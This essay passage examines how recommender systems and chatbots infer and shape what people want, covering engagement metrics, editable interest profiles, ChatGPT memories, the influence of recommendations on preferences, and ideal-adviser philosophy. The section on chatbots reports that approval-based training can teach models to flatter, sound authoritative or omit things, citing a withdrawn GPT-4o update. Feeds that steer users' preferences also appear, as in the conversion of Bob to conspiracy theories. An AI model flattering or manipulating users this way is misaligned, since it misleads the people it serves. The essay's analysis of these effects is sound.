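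In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

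Participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), but rated its political choices slightly lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm changed the tone of the feed more than it changed people's ratings. The posts it chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel angrier and also a little happier. Because participants had chosen which accounts to follow, the comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of following angry people.

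The researchers then reordered each person's roughly twenty posts according to that person's answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mostly because fewer posts came from the other political side. The share of posts attacking that side stayed about the same. People who get the feed they ask for may hear less from those they disagree with. The exercise used answers participants had already given, so it doesn't show how well a platform could predict them. It also doesn't show whether people would still like the feed after a month.

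Epstein and colleagues studied people's values instead of their ratings of posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and measured how much each person cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring. They then compared the results with the values that a language model detected in posts. People's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The feed from followed accounts roughly suited people, and the ranking tended to move it away from what they cared about. This pattern was stronger for Democrats. In a repeat of the study, the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly.

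Posts that people liked or reposted tended to express values they held, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). People often reply to something because they object to it, and a system that weights replies heavily may then show them more of it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on people's own engagement cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If they are right, part of the problem is the choice of weights, which a company can change without learning anything new about its users.

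Engagement and satisfaction also often go together. In experiments in 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months, and the time those users spent on the sites fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The chronological feeds also contained more material from untrustworthy sources, 70% more on Facebook. Removing the ranking removed its quality scores as well as its predictions of engagement, so users did not simply get the feed they would have chosen. In another experiment, which Milli and colleagues cite, researchers moved hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds, and people liked and shared as much as before. A platform could apparently show people less of what they say they don't want without losing likes and shares.

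### Surveys and return visits

The obvious way to learn what engagement misses is to ask users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already asking users about particular items, for example whether a post was worth their time. A platform can ask only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of items, so it trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Asking film enthusiasts for forecasts worked well on MovieLens, but each forecast was used for the person who made it.

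Predicted survey answers are much weaker evidence than real ones. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with people's real answers at about 0.2, which is also what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins. If Ruth has never answered a survey, the "worth your time" term in her score is mostly a guess based on other people's answers and on her own engagement, which is the evidence the survey was supposed to correct.

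The wording of survey questions matters too. Few people rate a post below 4 out of 5 when asked whether it was worth their time, so that question barely separates good posts from adequate ones. People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Some platforms try different wordings until the answers match a measure of quality they already use. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but a question chosen for that purpose is no longer an independent check on what users want.

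Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term user retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

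Showing that a new ranking improves people's lives is much harder. In experiments lasting up to six months, even large changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", it found no difference in their general well-being. An average could hide larger effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos. The comparison also misses effects on what people post, because those posts would reach users in both halves of the experiment. A company that wanted to rank by its users' interests would find it very hard to tell whether it had succeeded.

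Platforms also measure whether people come back. In Kleinberg's model this is better evidence than the length of a session, because Ruth's impulsive side can keep her watching but her reflective side decides whether to open the app. Two experiments fit that idea. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen. Facebook removed many of its quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was slightly more active than other users, but after two years it was less active.

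Return visits are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because people can return out of habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some participants to reduce their phone use for about three weeks, and they kept using their phones less after the payments stopped. If their earlier use had reflected only how much they valued it, they should have gone back to it. Ruth has opened her video app at eleven almost every night for a year, so this measure would place her among its most satisfied users, even though she may be opening it out of habit.

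### Controls, and steering by one's own clicks

Most feeds have buttons for hiding a post, blocking a topic or seeing less of something. Platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any such controls, apart from following accounts. Low use doesn't show that people are happy with their feeds. When Meta let users hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A system that treated an unchanged setting as evidence of what a user prefers would have reached opposite conclusions about many of the same people, depending on the default.

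The controls people do use are informative. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the "x" that removes a post, and using it in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%. But a click can improve the feed on average without doing much for the person who clicked. Ricks and McCrosky tested YouTube's buttons for the Mozilla Foundation in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). The most effective, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

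The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Platforms must also let users switch versions at any time, from the part of the site where the ranking appears.

Ruth could instead try to train the feed by ignoring some items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses a mathematical model to work out what this would take. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to start on an item, her impulsive side decides how long she stays, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most viewing.

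Suppose Ruth watches kitchen videos for 30 minutes once she starts and videos about novels for 10, although she gets more out of the ones about novels. If she always accepts both, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will recommend kitchen videos. Switching to novels would increase her viewing time only if she accepted fewer than one in three kitchen videos, because a third of 30 minutes is 10. Each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up with the feed that maximises their viewing time. Changing the recommendations is even harder if many other users do want kitchen videos, because Ruth then has to behave differently enough for the algorithm to distinguish her from them.

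A signal that takes a little effort to send helps a great deal. If Ruth can press an extra button that only registers her lack of interest, she doesn't have to look nearly as far ahead for steering to be worthwhile. This is a reason to build such buttons and make sure the system responds to them. The model has not been tested on real users. It also overstates their self-control by assuming that the reflective side fully controls whether to start, when Ruth is unlikely to turn down two in three kitchen videos at eleven at night.

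### Profiles that users can edit

Ruth can't learn what the system has concluded about her by pressing buttons on individual videos. Meta now shows some users part of their profile as a list of interests in plain language, which they can correct. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account of the system, describes how it works on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the system discards any without enough supporting events in the person's history. The person can then remove "Reality TV", for example, or add "Painting". The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so later viewing can't undo them.

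When 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% (roughly one in twenty of all those rated) were things they had watched without being interested in them, 29% were passing interests and 21% were of no interest at all. For broad topics, then, what people watch is a fairly good guide to what they recognise as their interests. The 88.5% figure doesn't cover interests missing from the lists, and the filter that makes the lists more accurate also leaves more interests out.

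Users can change what Instagram shows them by editing their interests. On the day users added interests, Instagram showed the average user a matching video for 79.6% of them. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, but an experiment that switched off the system's special treatment of added interests found that this treatment accounted for 33.5 percentage points. Removing a topic works less completely. An improved filter cut the reappearance of removed topics by 11.8%, which means the previous filter had let some through.

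Guo and colleagues also compared how people responded to videos that matched an interest they had declared and to other recommendations in the same feed. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others, and they used the feedback buttons much more favourably for the matching ones. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were more likely to skip it within three seconds. The comparison was not randomised, and the videos may have differed in length or quality, but the results are what we would expect if people ask for some things that hold their attention less well. A feed ranked by viewing time would push those videos down again, which may be why the system has to reserve places for them near the top.

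This would help Ruth with part of her problem. She could add "novels", and the app would keep recommending them even if she usually scrolled past. But her complaint about kitchen videos is that she watches two hours of them and would be happy with half an hour. She couldn't use a list of topics to set that limit, and if she deleted "restaurant kitchens" she would lose the videos she and her sister enjoy.

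### Inferring motives

A profile could be more useful if it recorded why people do things. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built software that tries to infer those reasons. It takes screenshots of someone's computer for several days, and language models turn them into factual observations. The software then finds observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive to explain them, first within each day and then across days. The same observation can support different motives. When someone is busy with administrative tasks, the software might infer that they take on too much if they have also volunteered for extra work, or that they are procrastinating if they have more urgent things to do.

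Nine participants rated the inferred motives alongside statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, the motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the participants, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's statements. The motives scored a little lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, but this difference could be due to chance. Twelve other people then rated suggestions from a personal agent. Suggestions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those based only on the task. Both kinds scored the same for immediate usefulness.

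Some participants said they had learned something new from the software. One thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. The software comes closer than any feed to knowing people better than they know themselves, in the sense of explaining their behavior better than they can. But the only test of accuracy was whether participants agreed, and people readily accept personality descriptions that would fit almost anyone. A stronger test would mix each participant's inferred motives with those inferred for others and check whether participants could pick out their own.

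The software also made mistakes that more data might not fix. It told one man that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and implied that this was a problem. He agreed about the tension, briefly wondered whether cooking too much had put his life in disarray, and decided it hadn't. The software had identified a real tension but misjudged what was good for him. Another participant found that several statements didn't sound like her because the software had recorded her activity only during spring break, which a longer record could correct.

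### What a chatbot remembers

Chatbots build profiles mainly from what people tell them, rather than by inferring their wants from clicks. ChatGPT can save facts about a user as "memories" and use them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without an explicit request.

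The researchers identified requests by searching the preceding message for words such as "remember" and "store", so they could have missed some, but a larger study suggests they didn't miss many. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the conversations of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings. They still found that over 95% of memories were unprompted, so hardly anyone is writing this profile deliberately. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete them.

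Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had told the chatbot. About half contained psychological information about the user, such as a fear of failure in making career decisions. A memory can accurately reflect what a person said and still repeat that person's mistake, such as Tom's old belief that he drank moderately.

A memory can also make something temporary look permanent. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. If Ruth asks one night why she can't sleep, the system might save that she has insomnia, when she is awake because she is still watching videos at one in the morning. She could correct that entry if she looked at the list. OpenAI has since introduced a background process, called "dreaming", that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations at once. Ruth may find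 it harder to spot a mistake in a summary of a hundred conversations than in a sentence she remembers typing.

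## Profiles that change the person they describe

A wrong entry in a profile can become true. If a chatbot wrongly records that Ruth has insomnia and keeps giving her advice about it, she may begin to worry about her sleep, and the worry may keep her awake. Anyone who checked the entry a year later would find it accurate, and might conclude that the chatbot had detected the problem before she did.

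A system may help bring about what it predicts, so accurate predictions are not enough to show that it knew someone well. People may adjust their ratings towards a prediction they have seen, or come to see themselves as the profile describes them. They may also try, and perhaps grow to like, whatever the system keeps recommending.

### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

MovieLens normally displays its predicted rating beside each film. Cosley, Lam and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) that people tend to rate items closer to the prediction on the screen, and pointed out that this could also make predictions for other users worse.

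The effect appears even when people have just had the experience they are rating. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, including two in which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The predicted rating acted as an anchor, as the last digits of people's social security numbers did when they priced chocolate and wine. Ruth may know better than anyone how much she is enjoying a programme, but the rating she gives it can still depend partly on the predicted rating she has seen.

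Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a displayed prediction pulls ratings a third of the way towards itself. Ruth would have given a film 3 stars, but the site predicts 4.5, so she gives it 3.5. The site records an error of 1 star when its real error was 1.5. In general, if the pull is a fraction *k* of the distance,

recorded error = (1 − *k*) × real error.

The site's errors shrink by a third, even though it has no new information about her taste. Any such bias would have favoured MovieLens when its predictions were compared with members' own forecasts, but the members' forecasts were still more accurate.

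*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes an experiment in which randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for digital songs, even after the researchers controlled for participants' preferences. So anchoring affects how people value things as well as the numbers they report, though paying more for a song doesn't mean enjoying it more.

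### Advertisements as labels

A recommendation can also change what people believe about themselves. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied advertisements that companies target at individuals based on what they do online. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that their browsing had triggered the advertisement, told others that it was based on facts such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

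Students who thought they were shown the advertisement because of their browsing were more likely to say it implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. The explanation based on age and gender had no such effect on buying. Since everyone saw the same advertisement, the difference came from the belief that someone had drawn a conclusion from their behaviour.

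In another experiment, people saw themselves as greener and were more willing to give money to an environmental cause when they thought an ad for an environmentally friendly product had been chosen for them based on their browsing. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, compares this to a classic finding that people who have given to charity are more likely to give again if someone calls them charitable.

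A company that had classed these people as green could count the donations as evidence that it was right, even though the classification had partly caused them. However, advertisements for outdoor products made no difference to people with no interest in the outdoors. A label apparently has to be plausible, so it may exaggerate a trait more easily than it creates one. The measurements also came soon after the advertisements, so students who felt more sophisticated may not have changed in a lasting way.

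### What repeated recommendations change

Aridor and colleagues ran a field experiment on MovieLens that followed 1,006 members for up to six months in 2021. For each member, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films from only one set. The researchers asked members what they expected of films in a second set, which brought those films to their attention without recommending them. Films in the third set were neither recommended nor asked about.

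Members watched about 1.2% of the films in the third set. Asking members about a film raised the figure by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the figure by 1.8 points, to about 3%. So of every 30 recommended films that members watched, they would have watched about 12 anyway. If MovieLens had counted all 30 as correct predictions of what members would watch, about 18 of them would have been correct only because it had recommended the films.

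Recommendations worked partly by changing expectations. When members were unsure about a film, recommending it made them more certain and moved the rating they expected to give closer to the site's prediction. They also became more likely to open the film's page and read about it. Watching a film made members more certain about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. Since people prefer films they feel certain about, a few early recommendations could lead someone to watch more of one kind of film without any change in taste.

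These results show that recommendations change what people expect and choose, but not that members came to like kinds of film they had disliked. That could happen too, since psychologists have long found that people often like a picture or a tune more after seeing or hearing it several times. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how much people enjoy the same kind of film before and after months of recommendations.

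### Whose wants to serve

If a system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide whether it should serve the person's earlier wants or their later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem formally. It gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind, written R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for everything that affects the person's judgement at the time, including beliefs and moods. The same person can therefore give the same action opposite scores on different days.

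In their main example, a feed can either show Bob conspiracy theories or not. The original Bob scores each day without them at 10 and each day with them at −100. If the feed shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next day and scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the feed stops, he becomes the original Bob again. The table gives the totals for five days, starting with the original Bob.

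| Whose scores count | Feed leaves him alone | Feed shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's, every day | 50 | −500 |
| Bob's as he is each day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob's as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |
| The converted Bob's, every day | −500 | 500 |

In the second row, the feed loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other four. Converting Bob totals 0 over two days, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but 100 over three days, compared with 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to this row, because they score each click as it happens and add up the scores. Such a system could convert Bob without anyone intending it to. By the fifth day, his profile would correctly record that he likes conspiracy theories, and he would agree if asked.

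Most people would say that the original Bob's scores should count. The paper gives a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired, scrolling through her phone on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the energetic Diana. A rule based only on the scores would have to treat the two cases alike, so the difference must lie in something the scores leave out, such as whether the change came about legitimately.

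Always serving the earlier person's wishes has other problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would try to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

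Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rule protects Bob but also prevents the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Making systems plan only for the short term prevents Bob's conversion but not clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces trust only later.

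These examples show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. The second row also assumes that the original Bob's −100 and the converted Bob's 100 are on the same scale and can be added. The original Bob could block the conversion by scoring it at −1,000, but then the converted Bob could raise his score too. Even without scores, there would still be a choice between earlier and later wants. Asking people whether they endorse what a system has done to them cannot settle that choice, because the system may have changed what they endorse.

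### Feeds that prompt self-discovery

Some changes look more like learning the truth. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown argues that recommendations can help people live authentically, which for him involves both understanding themselves and acting on desires they endorse. People often learn things about themselves from friends and relatives that they had missed through introspection. They might learn such things from a feed too, since it draws on behaviour that friends never see.

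The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who consult algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. In one of his examples, a wristband infers its wearer's mood from their tone of voice, and the wearer relies on its reading to announce that they are angry. Brown replies that House, by contrast, treated the recommendations as raising the question of whether she might be bisexual, and answered it herself. The recommender could be useful to her in this way without containing any judgement about her sexuality.

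But a recommendation may have nothing to do with the person's behaviour. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman from a conservative family, whose feed contains a lot of material aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like one, so she sees less of her relatives. But the feed may show her this material because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

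How much Farah should conclude from the posts depends on who else sees them. Suppose that before seeing them, she would have said there was a 20% chance that she behaves online like a conservative. If the app shows such posts to 60% of women who behave that way and 15% of women who don't, seeing them should raise her estimate to 50%. If it shows them to 60% of both groups because of where they live, her estimate should stay at 20%. She can't tell from her feed which is true.

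Brown therefore wants recommendations to come with explanations. "People like you watched this" would not help Farah unless it made clear whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. The experiments by Summers and colleagues support this, since students who thought an advertisement was based on their age and gender were no keener to buy. But the students were responding to an explanation that the researchers had assigned to them, so a false explanation can apparently change how people see themselves too. Explanations help only if they are true, and the most complex recommenders are hard even for their developers to explain.

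Sometimes the reason for a recommendation matters less. In another of Brown's examples, a married man named Hao already knows that he is bisexual, and his feed leads him to think about what that means to him. He could do this just as well if the feed were responding only to the fact that he lives in the Castro, a gay neighbourhood of San Francisco. House's case is harder to generalise from, because people who discover something important this way are more likely to have a story to tell than people who wonder for a week and decide that the feed was wrong.

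Giving users more control over their feeds could also prevent such discoveries. If Spotify had asked House what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she would probably not have asked for sapphic music. Brown suggests that an app could tell users they have been engaging with material popular with a certain group, and ask whether they want more. That is better than changing the feed silently, but similar messages acted as labels in the advertising experiments.

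### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can strengthen people's existing views of themselves. Developers train many chatbots partly on people's judgements of the answers. People make these judgements after reading an answer, so if it changes their minds, they judge it by their new views. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the third row of Bob's table, in which only his final opinion counts. They argue that, without special precautions, this training can teach a model to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

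In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, because the update had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users may like an agreeable answer when they read it but be worse off for it months later.

Flattery is especially misleading when the chatbot also saves what the user said. If Ruth says she would make an excellent teacher, and the chatbot warmly agrees and repeats this when she next asks about her career, she could mistake it for a second opinion. House's feed at least suggested something House hadn't already said about herself.

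### Telling discovery from influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe both histories for one person, but researchers can estimate the average difference by assigning people or items at random.

An app could test whether its recommendations change what users like by withholding some of its predictions. It could predict which subjects its users would enjoy, recommend a random half of them, and include the other half in the feed without marking them as recommendations, along with some subjects picked at random. Suppose users end up liking 20% of the random subjects, 30% of the predicted ones that the app didn't recommend and 40% of those it did. The app's knowledge of its users would then account for 10 percentage points and recommending the subjects for another 10. The app would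 have to hide its predictions when it asked for ratings, as Aridor and colleagues did by showing only a film's title and poster. Researchers would also need to know what people expected beforehand, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to ask them.

Researchers could also randomise the profiles. They would measure people's tastes, show some participants their own profile and others a stranger's, and measure again several months later. If people moved as far towards a stranger's profile as towards their own, later agreement with a profile would not be evidence that the profile had been right. The stranger's profile would have to be believable, or people might reject it as they did the outdoor advertisements. The experiment would be acceptable for tastes in music or food, but giving people false profiles of their sexuality or health could harm them.

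For those subjects, the best evidence may be what people wrote or did before the recommendations began. If House had discovered something that was already true, her old diaries, messages or searches might contain signs of it, though a lack of signs would prove little. The records would have to date from that time, because people tend to remember their past in light of what they now believe. Brown's explanations would also help, because a dated list of the choices that led to the playlist would let House check whether she had made them before the app started showing her similar things.

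## What a better-informed version of the person would want

Bob wants different things before and after his feed converts him, and serving either set of wants can go badly. A system could instead aim at what he would want for himself if he knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. This is the most attractive version of the idea that a system can know someone's interests better than they do, because the standard still comes from the person and the system supplies only information and clear thinking.

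### Railton's ideal adviser

Railton (1986) made this idea precise in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and complete and vivid knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A has an objective interest in whatever A+ would pick, and the facts about A that would lead A+ to pick it give A that interest. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

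Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, and how quickly they would help. If he were in Lonnie's place, he would want to drink them, so they are good for Lonnie even though Lonnie wants milk.

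Philosophers call A+ an ideal adviser because the question is what A+ would want for A, not for himself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article that applies these theories to AI, shows why the difference matters with the example of someone who wants to see a film. That person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and has no wish to look.

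On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make water good for him. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink it, but that desire doesn't make the water good for him. An AI system could therefore know what was good for Lonnie by recognising that he was dehydrated, as a doctor would, without simulating a perfect version of him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed in 2004 that advanced AI systems should follow something similar, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. For one person, the system would build a model that predicts their decisions and separate what they value from what they believe. It would then replace the beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones and see what decision the model predicts. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the system should bring them water. The hard part is separating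 values from beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system cannot do this from behaviour alone.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's wants determine their good should correct those wants at all. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares correcting them to charging a watch's battery. People charge the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Railton can reply that A+'s wants track the facts about A. He also points out that people who wonder whether something is really good for them usually suspect they know too little. Learning that they would still want it if they knew everything would ease that worry.

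### Comparing very different lives

Lonnie needs to know only one medical fact. Ruth, who is deciding whether to teach, would need an adviser who knew what the next thirty years would be like for her as a teacher and what they would be like in her present job. David Sobel (1994) argued that no one can know both from a single standpoint.

Sobel's argument rests on the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If Ruth-Plus taught for thirty years and then lived the office life, she would live it as a former teacher. Sobel considers wiping her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is not the same as living it. A Ruth who had stayed and grown ambitious might have been delighted by a promotion that would seem trivial to a Ruth who also remembers teaching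 a child to read.

Sobel has other objections. Ruth's outlook will change with age, so the informed versions of her at 35 and at 60 may disagree, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. The memory procedure might also drive Ruth-Plus mad. Or Ruth-Plus might find ordinary Ruth's life so limited compared with her own that she would think Ruth better off dead, much as people might judge life after a severe brain injury against the life they had before.

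The last two objections treat an imaginary standard too much like a human being, as *Against utilitarianism* argues. The difficulty of comparing lives is more serious. One reply is that the adviser can know what a life is like without adopting its outlook. In a comment on the article about ideal advisers, Yudkowsky notes that heroin would seem an excellent idea to him if he were addicted to it, but he wouldn't want an adviser to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. This is persuasive about heroin, but it judges his future values by his present ones, and the example of the man who would hate being a poet shows how that can go wrong.

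*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A system would simulate many versions of Ruth, developed from different ages and along different paths, and have them vote and make trades. No version would need to live more than one life, but this means none would have experienced all the alternatives, and the result could depend on which versions were included. If half the members had become teachers, half had stayed in the office, and each voted for her own life, the vote would be tied, and adding one more teacher would decide it.

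The article usefully distinguishes defining a person's good from estimating it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, but an estimate can help even if it is rough. If nearly every version of Ruth favoured teaching, including those who had stayed in the office, it would hardly matter which versions were chosen.

### An adviser who has changed too much

Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the adviser would still speak for the person. Norlin (1995) sets out her two arguments in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first is that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. For example, a woman may freely tell her friends their faults. To understand fully how this makes them feel, her adviser must empathise with them, and so may want her to stop. But if the woman has little empathy, she may not care what this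 more sensitive adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would.

Rosati's second argument is that such an adviser may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity, the adviser would have to take on such different characters that she would have no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine.

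In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers the first argument by counting people's ideals among their motivations. If the tactless woman would like to be a kinder person, the adviser is appealing to something she already cares about, but this answer doesn't help if she lacks that ideal.

Norlin suggests a less informed adviser. Both of Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but perhaps not to one who knows only as much as the actual person could take in. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that an informed self could reasonably want the actual person to want something only if it could reliably convey the information the person needs to form that desire rationally. Lonnie's case meets this condition because his dehydration could be explained to him in a sentence. An assistant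 that told Ruth she would want to teach if she knew what it knew, but couldn't explain why in terms she could follow, would not meet it.

A more modest adviser also makes the idea easier to test. Nobody can create Ruth-Plus, but researchers can give a real person more information and see what she wants.

### Experiences that change what people want

Some information may be impossible to give in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, which she calls transformative, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their central preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to have a child. If Paul is right, Ruth can't tell by imagining parenthood how much she would value it, and becoming a parent may change what she values.

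Many philosophers think people can learn more beforehand than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives some idea of what parenthood is like. Ruth often looks after her sister's children, so she has some evidence of what it would be like for her. Paul replies that someone with enough such experience may already have been transformed. Kind argues that the problem is one of imagination, and that a person could progress gradually from imagining babysitting to imagining parenthood.

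An AI system could draw on the reports of thousands of parents, but Moss explains why these might not give Ruth even a reliable probability. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Better records would solve the problem for epidurals, but for parenthood, the trait that makes Ruth unusual may be one that nobody has recorded.

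Even a perfect forecast would not remove the problem that Ruth's choice changes her values. Suppose the system correctly predicts that she will call having a child the best thing she ever did if she has one, and will be just as glad of her freedom if she doesn't. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that people's own judgement gives no unique answer in such cases, though measures of well-being might. Another reason for choosing, in Paul's view, is to discover what it is like to live with one's choices, even when they bring hardship (quoted in Rushton, *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*). A forecast of how happy Ruth would be leaves out the value of this discovery.

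### Helping people by their own judgement

The phrase "as judged by themselves" comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out to help people by that standard. A nudge steers people towards an option by changing how it is presented, without removing the others. In the best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, and Thaler and Sunstein think it should be what is best for the customers. A video feed also has to put something first.

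Customers in a cafeteria who take whatever food is at the front don't reveal which food they think is better for them. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that even these conditions may not reveal a settled preference.

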